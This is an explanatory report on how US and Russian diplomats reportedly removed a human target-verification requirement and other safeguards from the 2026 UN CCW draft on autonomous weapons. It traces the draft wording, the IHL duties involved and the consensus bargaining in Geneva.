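# The human check on AI-selected targets removed from the UN autonomous weapons draft in September 2026

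## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

On 26 September 2026 The Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats had removed a series of safeguards from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without human intervention. One of the deleted provisions would have required humans to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. The diplomats worked on the draft behind closed doors for roughly 15 hours at the end of talks in Geneva in early September, according to NV's summary of the Post's report, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The text is not binding, but states could later build a treaty on it.

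According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents its reporters had seen. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not answer the Post's requests for comment. This report calls the deleted provision the target-verification requirement. The Post's phrase is a journalist's paraphrase, and the diplomats' wording may have been narrower or looser.

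### What people do in an attack, and what they can leave to the weapon

An attack has three steps: identifying an object (working out whether it is a tank, a tractor or an ambulance), selecting it as the target, and engaging it, which means using force against it. The negotiators in Geneva based their definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) on these steps. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS as it stood on 18 December 2025, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

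Suppose a commander wants to use a drone carrying a warhead to destroy enemy armoured vehicles in a valley. There are three ways to divide the work.

1. A human approves each target. The drone sends back pictures, an operator picks out one vehicle, and the drone flies into that vehicle and no other. The usual label is "human in the loop".
2. A human supervises and can stop the weapon. The drone finds and attacks vehicles by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. This is "human on the loop".
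3. A human sets the target type, the area and the time, and the weapon finds its own targets. The commander enters armoured vehicles, this valley, the next two hours, and launches. Nobody looks at the particular vehicle before the warhead goes off. This is "human out of the loop", or full autonomy.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, matches these labels to the definitions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon's label depends on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch but counts as semi-autonomous because a human chose its target.

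An autonomous weapon need not contain any recent AI. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range and entered service in 1980. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no input from an operator. Its narrow job is much easier than that of a drone that searches for vehicles among farms and villages, because very little that flies straight at a warship at the speed of a missile is civilian.

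The first arrangement is harder to distinguish from full autonomy than the list suggests, because a human decides something in both. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon can still meet the definition even if a human operator set the parameters of the target. The chair of the talks was more specific on 4 September 2026, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. The chair said that if the people who plan or carry out an attack have determined the group of targets, such as a particular formation they have spotted, they have selected the targets. If they give the weapon only a category, and it works out which objects in that category to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. On that reading, a weapon that a human only supervises also seems to count as autonomous if it could complete all three steps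 without the supervisor. The Pentagon's categories, as the Congressional Research Service presents them, place supervised weapons in a separate category.

Decision-support systems, by contrast, propose or rank targets for people, who then decide whether to strike. US forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NV's account of the Post's reporting. Such a chatbot can list a building as a target but cannot fire at it, while the drone in the valley chooses a target and fires on its own.

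The Geneva text deals with weapons, and its definition does not cover target lists that software draws up for officers. The requirement that humans verify military targets identified by AI would therefore not have governed those lists even if it had survived, although it sounds like a rule for a chatbot that draws them up.

For the weapons that the text does cover, the requirement could mean that a human must verify every individual target before the weapon fires. The weapon would then no longer operate without human intervention, and the rule would come close to a ban on letting weapons find their own targets. The requirement could also mean that a human need only verify in advance that a type of target, in a given place and for a given time, is military, in which case commanders could go on using such weapons much as before. The Post's paraphrase is compatible with both readings.

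### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

The states in Geneva agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. The drafts repeatedly mention three IHL duties without defining them.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Whether the drone in the valley can meet this duty depends partly on whether its sensors can tell a troop carrier from a digger.

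Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Image-recognition software may not distinguish a tank in an empty field from the same tank beside a school, though they are different cases in law. The tank can also move from the field to the school after the weapon is launched.

Precaution is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. It includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be. That last requirement is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody is watching. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published six days before the final session opened, discusses the duty to verify and how it bears on the Geneva draft. It is disputed whether that duty already requires a human to look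 at each target a machine has found.

All three duties fall on states, the parties to a conflict and individuals, and the negotiators wrote into the December 2025 draft that none falls on a machine. A commander who launches the drone with a target type, an area and a time must therefore satisfy the law before launch, for vehicles that no one has seen yet. In response, the drafts called broadly for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some states think this leaves an accountability gap that only new rules can close, while Russia and the United States, among others, hold that existing law is enough, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

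### The Convention, the Group and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers, are in five attached protocols. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly had a sixth protocol in mind.

The parties decide by consensus, which here means that they adopt a text only if none objects. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says this gives either Russia or the United States a veto over any move towards binding rules. Formally, every other party has the same veto. A large majority can do little under this rule except put pressure on those who object.

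The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the Group consists of state delegations, and any party can take part. By 2018 it had four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how humans and machines should interact, or no new measures. It produced a list of guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019, but could not choose among the options. In December 2021 many countries wanted a ban, but the effort failed for lack of consensus. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents.

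The parties set the mandate for the 2026 text in 2023 and avoided that quarrel. They told the Group to "formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". The elements are a definition, some prohibitions and some requirements, written as paragraphs that a later agreement could adopt. The mandate left open whether that agreement would be a treaty or something weaker, so that states which reject a treaty could still take part in the drafting. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, read the mandate out when he opened the final session on 31 August 2026. "Nothing less, but also nothing more," he told the delegates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

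In den Bosch gave the Group a rolling text to debate in 2024. It was a draft of the elements, which he revised as the talks went on and folded into the Group's draft report in July 2026. The Group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years, with informal consultations in between. The December 2025 version opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This meant that no state had given any paragraph final approval, so a paragraph could still be removed on the last night after two years of meetings.

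The text was non-binding, but its wording mattered because it could become the basis for a binding treaty. The Group's report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, with a recommendation that the parties endorse the elements and decide how to continue the work. The conference could open negotiations on a binding protocol. By the end of the September session, 76 states supported such negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had already called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument and wanted negotiations to take place in 2027.

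States on the other side took the prospect just as seriously. In the UN-transcribed session on 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that by accepting the word "must" in several paragraphs, it was not conceding that those paragraphs reflect settled customary law, and that the Group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. The number of reservations suggests that Türkiye did not consider the text harmless.

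The consensus rule also helps explain why states that wanted more in the text still accepted it. Their alternative was no text at all, after three years of work and with the mandate running out. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that important paragraphs had been removed at the last minute. In the same speech, it urged the parties to negotiate a protocol based on what remained. The statement appears in the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

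The September report leaves states free to reopen any of it, since the Group recommended the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In November the Review Conference gave the parties two years to propose binding or non-binding rules but did not open treaty negotiations, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. The parties will again work by consensus, so a state that wants to restore the target-verification requirement will have to persuade every other party, including the two whose diplomats reportedly removed it.

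## What the drafts required of humans

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 dealt with the human role in two paragraphs. One set out the principle that the use of autonomous weapons needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with international law. The other listed five measures through which states should put that principle into practice. The first measure, paragraph 7A of Box III, is the part of the text most similar to the target-verification requirement. It called for a responsible chain of command and control, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human", who was to consider in particular "the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". It also called for due regard for ethical considerations.

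The requirement described by the Post was more concrete. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report, says the diplomats removed a rule requiring a human to check AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS describes it as a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. In both summaries a person examines the target, whereas under paragraph 7A a person examines whether the attacker is meeting its legal obligations. Somebody could do that with a map, the weapon's test results and a report on where civilians are, without seeing the object the weapon will hit. Paragraph 7A also set no time for the assessment, while the Post's requirement applied before the strike.

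Paragraph 7A was also weak because it used only "should" for the five measures states were to take, while other parts of the December draft used "must" and "it is prohibited". The words "inter alia" also meant that the five measures were only examples. A government that preferred another way of keeping control could have argued that it was still following the text.

### The wording from December to September

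UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four later versions: a rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1), a revision of 3 September (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1) and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). It also lists two papers of additional suggestions from the chair, one of them only about the definition of an autonomous weapon. The chair dropped and split paragraphs, so the paragraph numbers changed and readers have to match provisions by content.

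The June text kept at least one phrase from the December definition, "functionally integrated technological components", which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The September text does not contain that phrase.

In the July draft the principle and the measures were in paragraph 36. Bonnie Docherty went through them on 1 September in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement urging delegates to keep the paragraph. She named four components:

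- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can judge whether the weapon's use meets legal duties and takes account of ethics
- limits on how large an operation may be, what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times
- a guarantee that the weapon cannot alter its targets or its mission parameters by itself
- a way to switch the weapon off or make it harmless.

All four measures have counterparts in the December text. The clause on parameters may have become stronger, because the December version mentioned only "mission parameters" and ruled out only significant changes to them. December's fifth measure confined the weapons to a perimeter and to "military objects", but by July only the perimeter limit remained.

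The chair presented his revision on the morning of 3 September. He split one sub-paragraph in two because some delegations had told him that its main point was at the beginning. He kept the remainder as a new sub-paragraph because it "remains an essential measure for many", according to the automatic United Nations transcript, which omits the letter of the original sub-paragraph.

Two clues suggest that he had split the successor to paragraph 7A. First, he described the split before he turned to the other sub-paragraphs, and the chain of command was the first measure on the list. Second, Docherty had listed the clause on mission parameters third of four, but Türkiye cited it as 36(d) on 4 September, according to a separate United Nations transcript, so an extra sub-paragraph apparently now came before it. If this is right, the human assessment of legality and the reference to ethics were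 in their own sub-paragraph by the last day, and negotiators could delete it without changing the chain of command.

A smaller change affected the word "human". Docherty had asked the chair to link it to both "judgment" and "control", which suggests that the chair's additional suggestions had loosened the link. When the chair presented the final report the following week, he spoke of how states exercise "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye used the same order. "Human judgement and control" most naturally means that humans do both. With the order reversed, "human" applies only to judgement, and a state could argue that software may supply some of the control. Human Rights Watch did not read it that way, and counted the affirmation of human control and judgement among the final report's positive elements.

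The table matches the main provisions by content. "Probably" marks an inference.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle on the human role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| A human assesses legal obligations | Yes (7A) | Yes | Probably cut |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Yes (7A) | Yes | Cut |
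| Limits on target type, time, area and number of engagements | Yes (7B) | Yes | Probably kept |
| Changes to mission parameters need a human | Yes (7C) | Yes | Probably kept |
| Use only against military objects | Yes (7E) | No | Probably not restored |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No | Yes | Cut |
| No making or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes | Cut on 3 September |
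| International law beyond IHL | Yes | Yes | Cut |
| Design and development | Yes | Yes | Cut |

### The sentence the Post most probably meant

The removed check was most likely the human assessment of legal obligations. The July draft is much less likely to have included a duty to verify each target. Human Rights Watch went through paragraph 36 point by point because it wanted states to keep it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also described the paragraph's sub-paragraphs as essential. Neither mentions a check on individual targets, and two organisations campaigning for human control are very unlikely to have overlooked one.

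On 3 September the chair again announced no rule requiring a human to approve every target. That day the United States told the meeting that the text balanced the elements it cared about, although it still wanted to correct the draft's account of the law. Russia called the text a step in the right direction. Both would probably have reacted differently to such a rule. It could still have been added during the private bargaining that followed and removed before adoption, but there was very little time for both.

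The assessment clause also fits the rest of the Post's report. It refers to a human and to identification and selection. In December it was in the same sentence as the reference to ethical considerations, which the Post and Human Rights Watch both list among the deletions, so a single cut could have removed both. A journalist might well describe a deleted line about a human assessing the effects of a weapon's "identification" function as humans verifying targets that AI had identified.

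The Post was probably describing paragraph 7A. The main evidence against this is Human Rights Watch's list of deletions, which includes neither a target-verification requirement nor the assessment of legality. Docherty had asked states to keep that assessment only days earlier, so if they deleted it, its absence from the list is odd. Human Rights Watch, her organisation, may have treated it as part of the cut to ethical considerations, since the two belonged together. Or the diplomats may have removed only the words on ethics and left the assessment in place, in which case the Post was describing some other line.

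The removed check is unlikely to have been a rule about decision-support systems, because the text doesn't cover them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said an earlier rolling text didn't cover them either, and gave Israel's reported use of such software in Gaza as an example.

### Three readings, tried on a radar-hunting munition

Suppose a brigade wants to clear a path for its aircraft and launches a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. This one detects air-defence radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on any radar that matches. "Humans verify military targets identified by AI before a strike" could mean three things for the brigade.

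The Post's words most naturally mean that a human approves each target, because the AI identifies, the human verifies and the weapon strikes, in that order. The munition picks up a signal and sends the source's position, and perhaps a picture, to an operator, who checks that the source is an enemy radar, looks at what is around it and approves or refuses the attack.

**Approval of a target class within limits.** Before launch, the commander confirms that every radar model in the library is military and limits the munition to one attack within two hours, inside a 20-by-20-kilometre square. A human has verified that this kind of object is a military target, but nobody verifies the source of a particular signal after launch, even if a civilian weather radar inside the square transmits something similar.

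Paragraph 7B of the December draft covered most of this separately, calling for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. The July draft had the same limits, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions. If the requirement to verify targets meant approving a class of targets, removing it probably changed little in practice.

In a **legal assessment before launch**, the commander and a legal adviser study how the munition performed in tests, what stands near the known radar sites and how much civilian harm to expect, then decide whether the launch would be lawful. This is the closest to paragraph 7A, although that paragraph did not say "before launch". It goes further than class approval because a commander who is certain that a radar model is military can still refuse to launch when the enemy has parked its radars in hospital grounds.

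The requirements differ in practice when something changes while the munition is in the air. Suppose that forty minutes after launch, an enemy crew drives a radar truck into a schoolyard and switches it on. An operator who must approve each target can see the school and withhold approval. Under class approval, the munition attacks because the truck is a listed model inside the square. It also attacks after a legal assessment, unless the assessors foresaw such a move and set tighter limits. Another December measure called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, but that helps only if someone is watching.

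If the diplomats deleted the successor to paragraph 7A, they deleted a duty that would have mattered when the commander was deciding whether a munition that cannot recognise a school should fly over that area. The duty would not by itself have protected the school.

### When human approval takes a weapon outside the definition

Requiring a human to approve each target is hard to reconcile with the definition of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25. The final report defines one as a combination of weapons and technological components that can carry out all three steps of an attack, with deadly effect, while no human operator intervenes. A munition built so that it cannot dive on a radar until an operator approves the target cannot complete all three steps alone, so it does not meet this definition. The approval requirement would therefore not apply to a weapon designed to comply with it.

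The difficulty is smaller for a munition with two modes, a manual one that waits for approval and an automatic one that does not. Under the chair's capability test, such a munition counts as autonomous even when its operator is using the manual mode, so a rule requiring approval of each target would still apply to it. In effect, the rule would bar commanders from ever using the automatic mode. This is coherent, but armed forces would be buying a capability they could not use, and few of the states developing such weapons would accept that.

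Because the emphasis is on capability, a munition aimed at equipment can also count as "lethal". The brigade wants to destroy an antenna, but a crew may be sitting next to it. The chair said that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, and the Group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. A radar-hunting munition that can kill the crew is therefore covered, even if its maker sells it as a weapon against electronics.

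The first sentence of sub-paragraph 25(a) covers categories of targets, and a weapon given such categories still counts as autonomous. The second sentence covers a "specific group of targets" that the people behind the attack have determined themselves.

Suppose reconnaissance has found an air-defence battery with three radars, and the commander orders the munition to attack that battery. The chair's explanation implies that because the people in charge determined the group, they and not the weapon selected the targets, so this use falls outside the definition. The munition still picks which of the three radars to hit. If the commander instead orders an attack on any radar of certain models within the square, the munition counts as autonomous. In neither case has a human checked the individual radar, so the definition draws a different line from the one the target-verification requirement,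 on its strictest reading, would have drawn.

The sentence on groups is also hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability. If the brigade gives the same munition one order on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the munition's capability stays the same, but its status under 25(a) seems to depend on the order. The chair asked delegations to read the two sentences "together and consistently" and to treat the whole paragraph as a package, but this does not resolve the case. The case becomes harder if the battery drives away and another unit's radar arrives in its place. A munition that recognises only signals cannot distinguish the two, so the commander's "specific group" has become a category even though no one has changed the order.

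In EJIL: Talk!, Sari also questions which components count as part of the weapon. The final definition replaced "functionally integrated" components with components "operating together". The chair told delegates on 31 August that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. The old wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery could fire without the data. Sari argues that under the new wording, a network of sensors and analytical software might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack, and that the components making up the weapon could change from one attack to the next.

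The change of wording matters for the human check because the software that finds a radar may run at headquarters rather than on the munition. As long as an officer reads its output and decides, the software is a decision-support system. If the network can also pass the position straight to the munition, the whole combination may meet the definition. Although the change did not appear to concern human control, it may have brought some targeting software closer to being covered by the draft just as the draft's safeguards were shrinking.

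### What else the negotiators cut, and what they kept

The draft had already lost some restrictions before the final session. The ICRC complained in August that it no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. An autonomous weapon sent to attack the bus may arrive after it has become civilian again, which is much less likely to happen with a tank.

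For the brigade, the restriction would have allowed the munition to target army radars but not an airport radar that the enemy had borrowed. The ICRC cited paragraph 7E of the December draft as one source of the restriction. That paragraph referred only to "military objects", without "by nature", and read literally, it could include the bus while the soldiers were on board. The ICRC proposed putting the narrower wording in paragraph 36. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the December and July drafts did not contain.

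The chair removed another provision on 3 September. Under the December version, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. By July this provision was paragraph 34. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties. He therefore dropped the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium expressed regret the same day. The chair also removed a reference to technology from the paragraph on the application of existing law.

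The remaining deletions came after that revision. Human Rights Watch lists four changes beyond those the chair had announced to earlier drafts, and says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text.

The requirement that bore most directly on the human role was in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which required the weapons' operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In ordinary usage, a weapon is predictable if people can foresee how it will behave, and reliable if it consistently performs as intended. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what happened, and explainable if people can understand why it classified an object as a target. The December draft contains none of the four terms. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed the introduction of three of them, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026),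 a transcript of that afternoon's debate. Delegations were still arguing about whether to qualify the terms with words like "adequately".

The next day the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terms as agreed concepts of IHL, or thought that states had no shared interpretation of them. He kept the terms, with added explanation, because they mattered to many other delegations, but they did not appear in the final report. This is a substantial loss compared with July, although negotiators had added the terms only after December.

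The ICRC had argued that predictability and reliability are essential to meaningful human control. In the radar example, an operator who approves each target can catch some of the munition's mistakes, but a commander who makes a legal assessment before launch never sees the radar and depends entirely on knowing how the munition behaves. If the deleted human check was only a legal assessment, the loss of predictability and reliability may matter more to civilians than the loss of the check.

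References to design and development were also removed. The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the design, development and use of the weapons. Without those references, the text applies mainly to the commander and much less to the ministry that specifies the weapon or the company that builds it. If a munition is built without a camera or a radio link, an operator has no way to approve a target, whatever the rules on its use.

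The negotiators also narrowed the law the text refers to. Paragraph 35 of the July draft mentioned "applicable international law, in particular IHL", which Docherty had praised because it left room for human rights law. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version covers only IHL. The chair described it to the preparatory meeting a little more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Either way, the change matters most outside war. The ICRC had warned that police and security forces might use autonomous weapons against people. In that setting, human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

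The fourth change removed ethical considerations. The December wording required only "due regard" for them, which is a weak obligation, but it reflected the idea that there can be lawful attacks a commander should still not leave to a machine.

Much of the draft remained after the human check was removed. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report covered the definition, the application of IHL with related prohibitions, the requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He added that it also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, so paragraph 36 still contained more than a general principle. Human Rights Watch confirms that restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law remained. Türkiye referred to paragraphs 36(d) and 37 on 4 September, which indicates that the clause on mission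 parameters and the duty to conduct legal reviews were still in the text hours before adoption.

The draft still requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, which partly replaces the deleted technical terms. The December draft had gone further, asking states to ensure through testing, guidance and training that commanders and operators actually understood what the weapons could and could not do. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that it was possible. For the brigade, that means the state should be able to show that its officers had the means to learn how the munition distinguishes one radar from another, but not necessarily that the officer who launched it had learned this.

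## How the wording was changed, and what followed in November

The Group's last session ran from Monday 31 August 2026 into the early hours of Saturday 5 September. The United Nations filmed the formal meetings and published automatic transcripts, so there is a public record of the first four days, though it has gaps. Most of the changes the Post described were made in private at the very end of the session.

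### A draft that nobody rejected

In den Bosch opened the session with five days to turn the July draft into a final report. On Tuesday Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo 12 years of progress. By Wednesday much of the work had moved out of the formal meetings. The United Nations recording of that afternoon's meeting lasts only 50 minutes, and the chair mentioned the next morning that delegates had continued in the evening to discuss the paragraph on the human role.

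He circulated a revised draft on Thursday morning, gave delegations until 12:30 to read it and then asked for first reactions. Fifteen delegations spoke before lunch, and none rejected the text, according to the transcript (United Nations, 2026). Brazil and Canada called it a "landing zone", meaning wording that opposing sides can agree on, and Switzerland saw it as a possible one. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the draft more or less as it stood.

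Several delegations also warned against further cuts, evidently expecting someone to ask for them. Switzerland said the draft was the minimum it needed and that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil called wholesale deletions "untenable", and Belgium said the only way to build from there was up.

Russia and the United States both welcomed the draft, with reservations. Russia said that parts of it were new and that its delegation had not yet had time to study them. The US delegate was content with the draft's structure and thought it a good enough basis for further work, but wanted the wording changed so that it stated legal principles accurately and made clear which sentences did not express a legal principle.

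The US delegate called this a technical exercise. It could still remove a lot of the text, because states disagree about whether the law requires a human to check each target, which makes it hard to present a sentence on such a check as settled law. The chair agreed that the Group had to get the law right, but added in French that delegates should not be overzealous.

He then took the most contested paragraphs out of the public debate. Delegates were to go through the draft paragraph by paragraph that afternoon, skipping paragraph 25, which contains the definition, and paragraphs 34 to 37, which he sent to an informal meeting that night. Australia's delegate noted that the informal meeting would deal with the role of the human. The chair explained that many delegations regarded the four paragraphs as a package, and that an informal setting was better for adjusting it. Delegates at such a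 meeting can try out a concession without committing their governments, and because there is no transcript, outsiders cannot establish afterwards who asked for what.

### The last day

The Group did not meet formally until Friday afternoon, when the chair put the current text on a screen and read out how the Group understood the definition. Only Türkiye asked to speak. Its delegate had prepared a statement to give after adoption, but said that this would no longer be possible. The statement referred to "the paragraphs we agreed on so far", so other paragraphs were still open.

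In one of its reservations, Türkiye says it does not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. This bears directly on the human check, because it would allow a commander to launch a weapon with limits on its targets and leave the remaining decisions to the machine.

The chair then stopped the clock and asked delegates to return at 19:30 to finalise and adopt the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its last permitted day by treating that day as unfinished. This is why the chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on Saturday.

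The recording of Friday's formal meeting now runs nine minutes, down from three hours and 14 minutes, according to a notice on the United Nations page. The explanation is probably innocent. The transcript of the longer version contains only about a thousand words, or roughly nine minutes of speech, and the microphones probably picked up little else while the delegates negotiated elsewhere.

The Post's report is the fullest account of the hours without cameras. US and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours, according to the report as quoted by NV. Each of the two governments had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the diplomatic presence of other delegations, and the changes came so quickly that smaller delegations could not keep up. One of the Post's sources compared the process to death from a thousand paper cuts, InternetUA reports. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*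 (谭, 2026), a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, places the changes on the final day and says civil society observers were not in the room.

The 15 hours cannot all have come after 19:30 on Friday, because even a meeting that ran until 05:00 would have lasted only nine and a half hours. If the talks ended at 02:00, for instance, 15 hours earlier would have been 11:00 on Friday. The Post was therefore probably describing all of Friday's informal bargaining, with the short formal meeting somewhere in the middle, and may also have included some of Thursday night.

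The Post also relied on documents, but its three sources may not have been neutral. The remark about paper cuts suggests that at least one of them disliked the outcome. Neither government has given the newspaper its own account.

### Who removed which words

There is good evidence that the United States and Russia pressed for late deletions. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cited two diplomatic sources in a Reuters report on Friday who said the two countries had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that a majority supported. One source feared that key provisions could be dropped after several years of discussion. Defense News carried the story at about 5:30 p.m. Geneva time, two hours before delegates were due to reconvene, so the sources were describing events as they happened and could not yet have been looking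 for someone to blame for the result.

Reuters published before the adoption, so it could report what the two governments had proposed but not which proposals succeeded. Human Rights Watch wrote afterwards that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference the following week, Austria blamed "a few delegations", without naming them, for many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama, Brazil, Mexico and Cuba also expressed regret at the losses without saying who had caused them.

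These accounts overlap more than they seem to. The Post quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch on the make-up of the US team, so the newspaper and the organisation may have drawn on some of the same people. Observers were not in the closed meeting, so Human Rights Watch must have relied on delegates to learn who had insisted on what, but it could see what had been removed by comparing the final report with the earlier drafts.

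Of the two lists of deletions, only the Post's includes the human check. Panama came closest to confirming that deletion when it told the preparatory meeting that the report lacked ethical considerations and some measures for applying human judgement and control in practice. Panama's statement makes it somewhat more likely that the Post meant the human assessment of legal obligations, which appeared next to the reference to ethics in the December draft. But Panama did not mention targets, and the English text of its statement appears to be a machine transcript of an interpreter.

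Other delegations pointed to losses that are on neither list. Brazil complained that the final report did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. France named several matters that were missing or needed more expert discussion, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still citing the clause on those limits on Friday afternoon. Negotiators may have weakened it that evening, or France may only have wanted more detail.

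Nobody has said publicly which of the two governments asked for which deletion. The summaries of the Post's reporting treat the US and Russian diplomats as a single group. NV writes that the diplomats removed the provisions, another summary says they pushed for the removal, and IANS says they forced it. The last two accounts are probably more accurate, because a delegation cannot delete a sentence from the chair's draft by itself and can only refuse to accept a report that contains it.

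The UN transcripts show that neither Russia nor the United States asked for any particular deletion at Thursday's midday meeting. The chair had already removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons that morning, so that cut was not made during the 15 hours, regardless of who had objected to the paragraph beforehand.

Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts and in places transcribed the chair's "para" as "power", so a single odd word is weak evidence. The reversed order of "control and human judgement" is more reliable because it also appears in the statements of the United States, Brazil and Singapore at the preparatory meeting.

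The two governments' statements that week are consistent with the Post's account but do not confirm it. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. It added that the Group had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons and on when states should review modified ones. This may be a diplomatic way of describing some of the cuts. Russia said that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of human control. A common duty to check targets would have been incompatible with that position, but this does not prove that Russia asked for the deletion.

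### How a sentence disappears without a vote

Suppose 126 of the 128 parties want to keep a sentence and two want to remove it. A majority vote would keep it, but in the Group the two can tell the chair that they will object to the report as long as it contains the sentence. Because nothing in the Group was agreed until everything was agreed, their objection would also hold up the definition, the prohibitions and every other paragraph. The chair can then ask the other delegations whether they prefer a report without the sentence or no report. If none of them insists on keeping the sentence, it is removed without any state having to vote against it.

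The two can repeat this with the next sentence. In an invented example, a government values Thursday's draft at 100 points and a failed session at zero, and it loses eight points with each deletion. It should accept the first cut, because 92 is better than zero, and by the same reasoning it should accept the tenth, which leaves it with 20. A series of small cuts can remove most of the draft's value in this way because Thursday's draft is no longer on offer, so at each step the government compares the remaining text with no report at all.

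A government can try to prevent this by announcing early that it will accept no more cuts. Switzerland and Brazil came close to doing so on Thursday. They had the same veto as Russia and the United States, but their threat to use it was less believable. If the report fails, a government that wants new rules loses three years of work, while one that considers existing law sufficient keeps the rules it already prefers. This difference probably influenced the direction of the changes more than the number of lawyers did.

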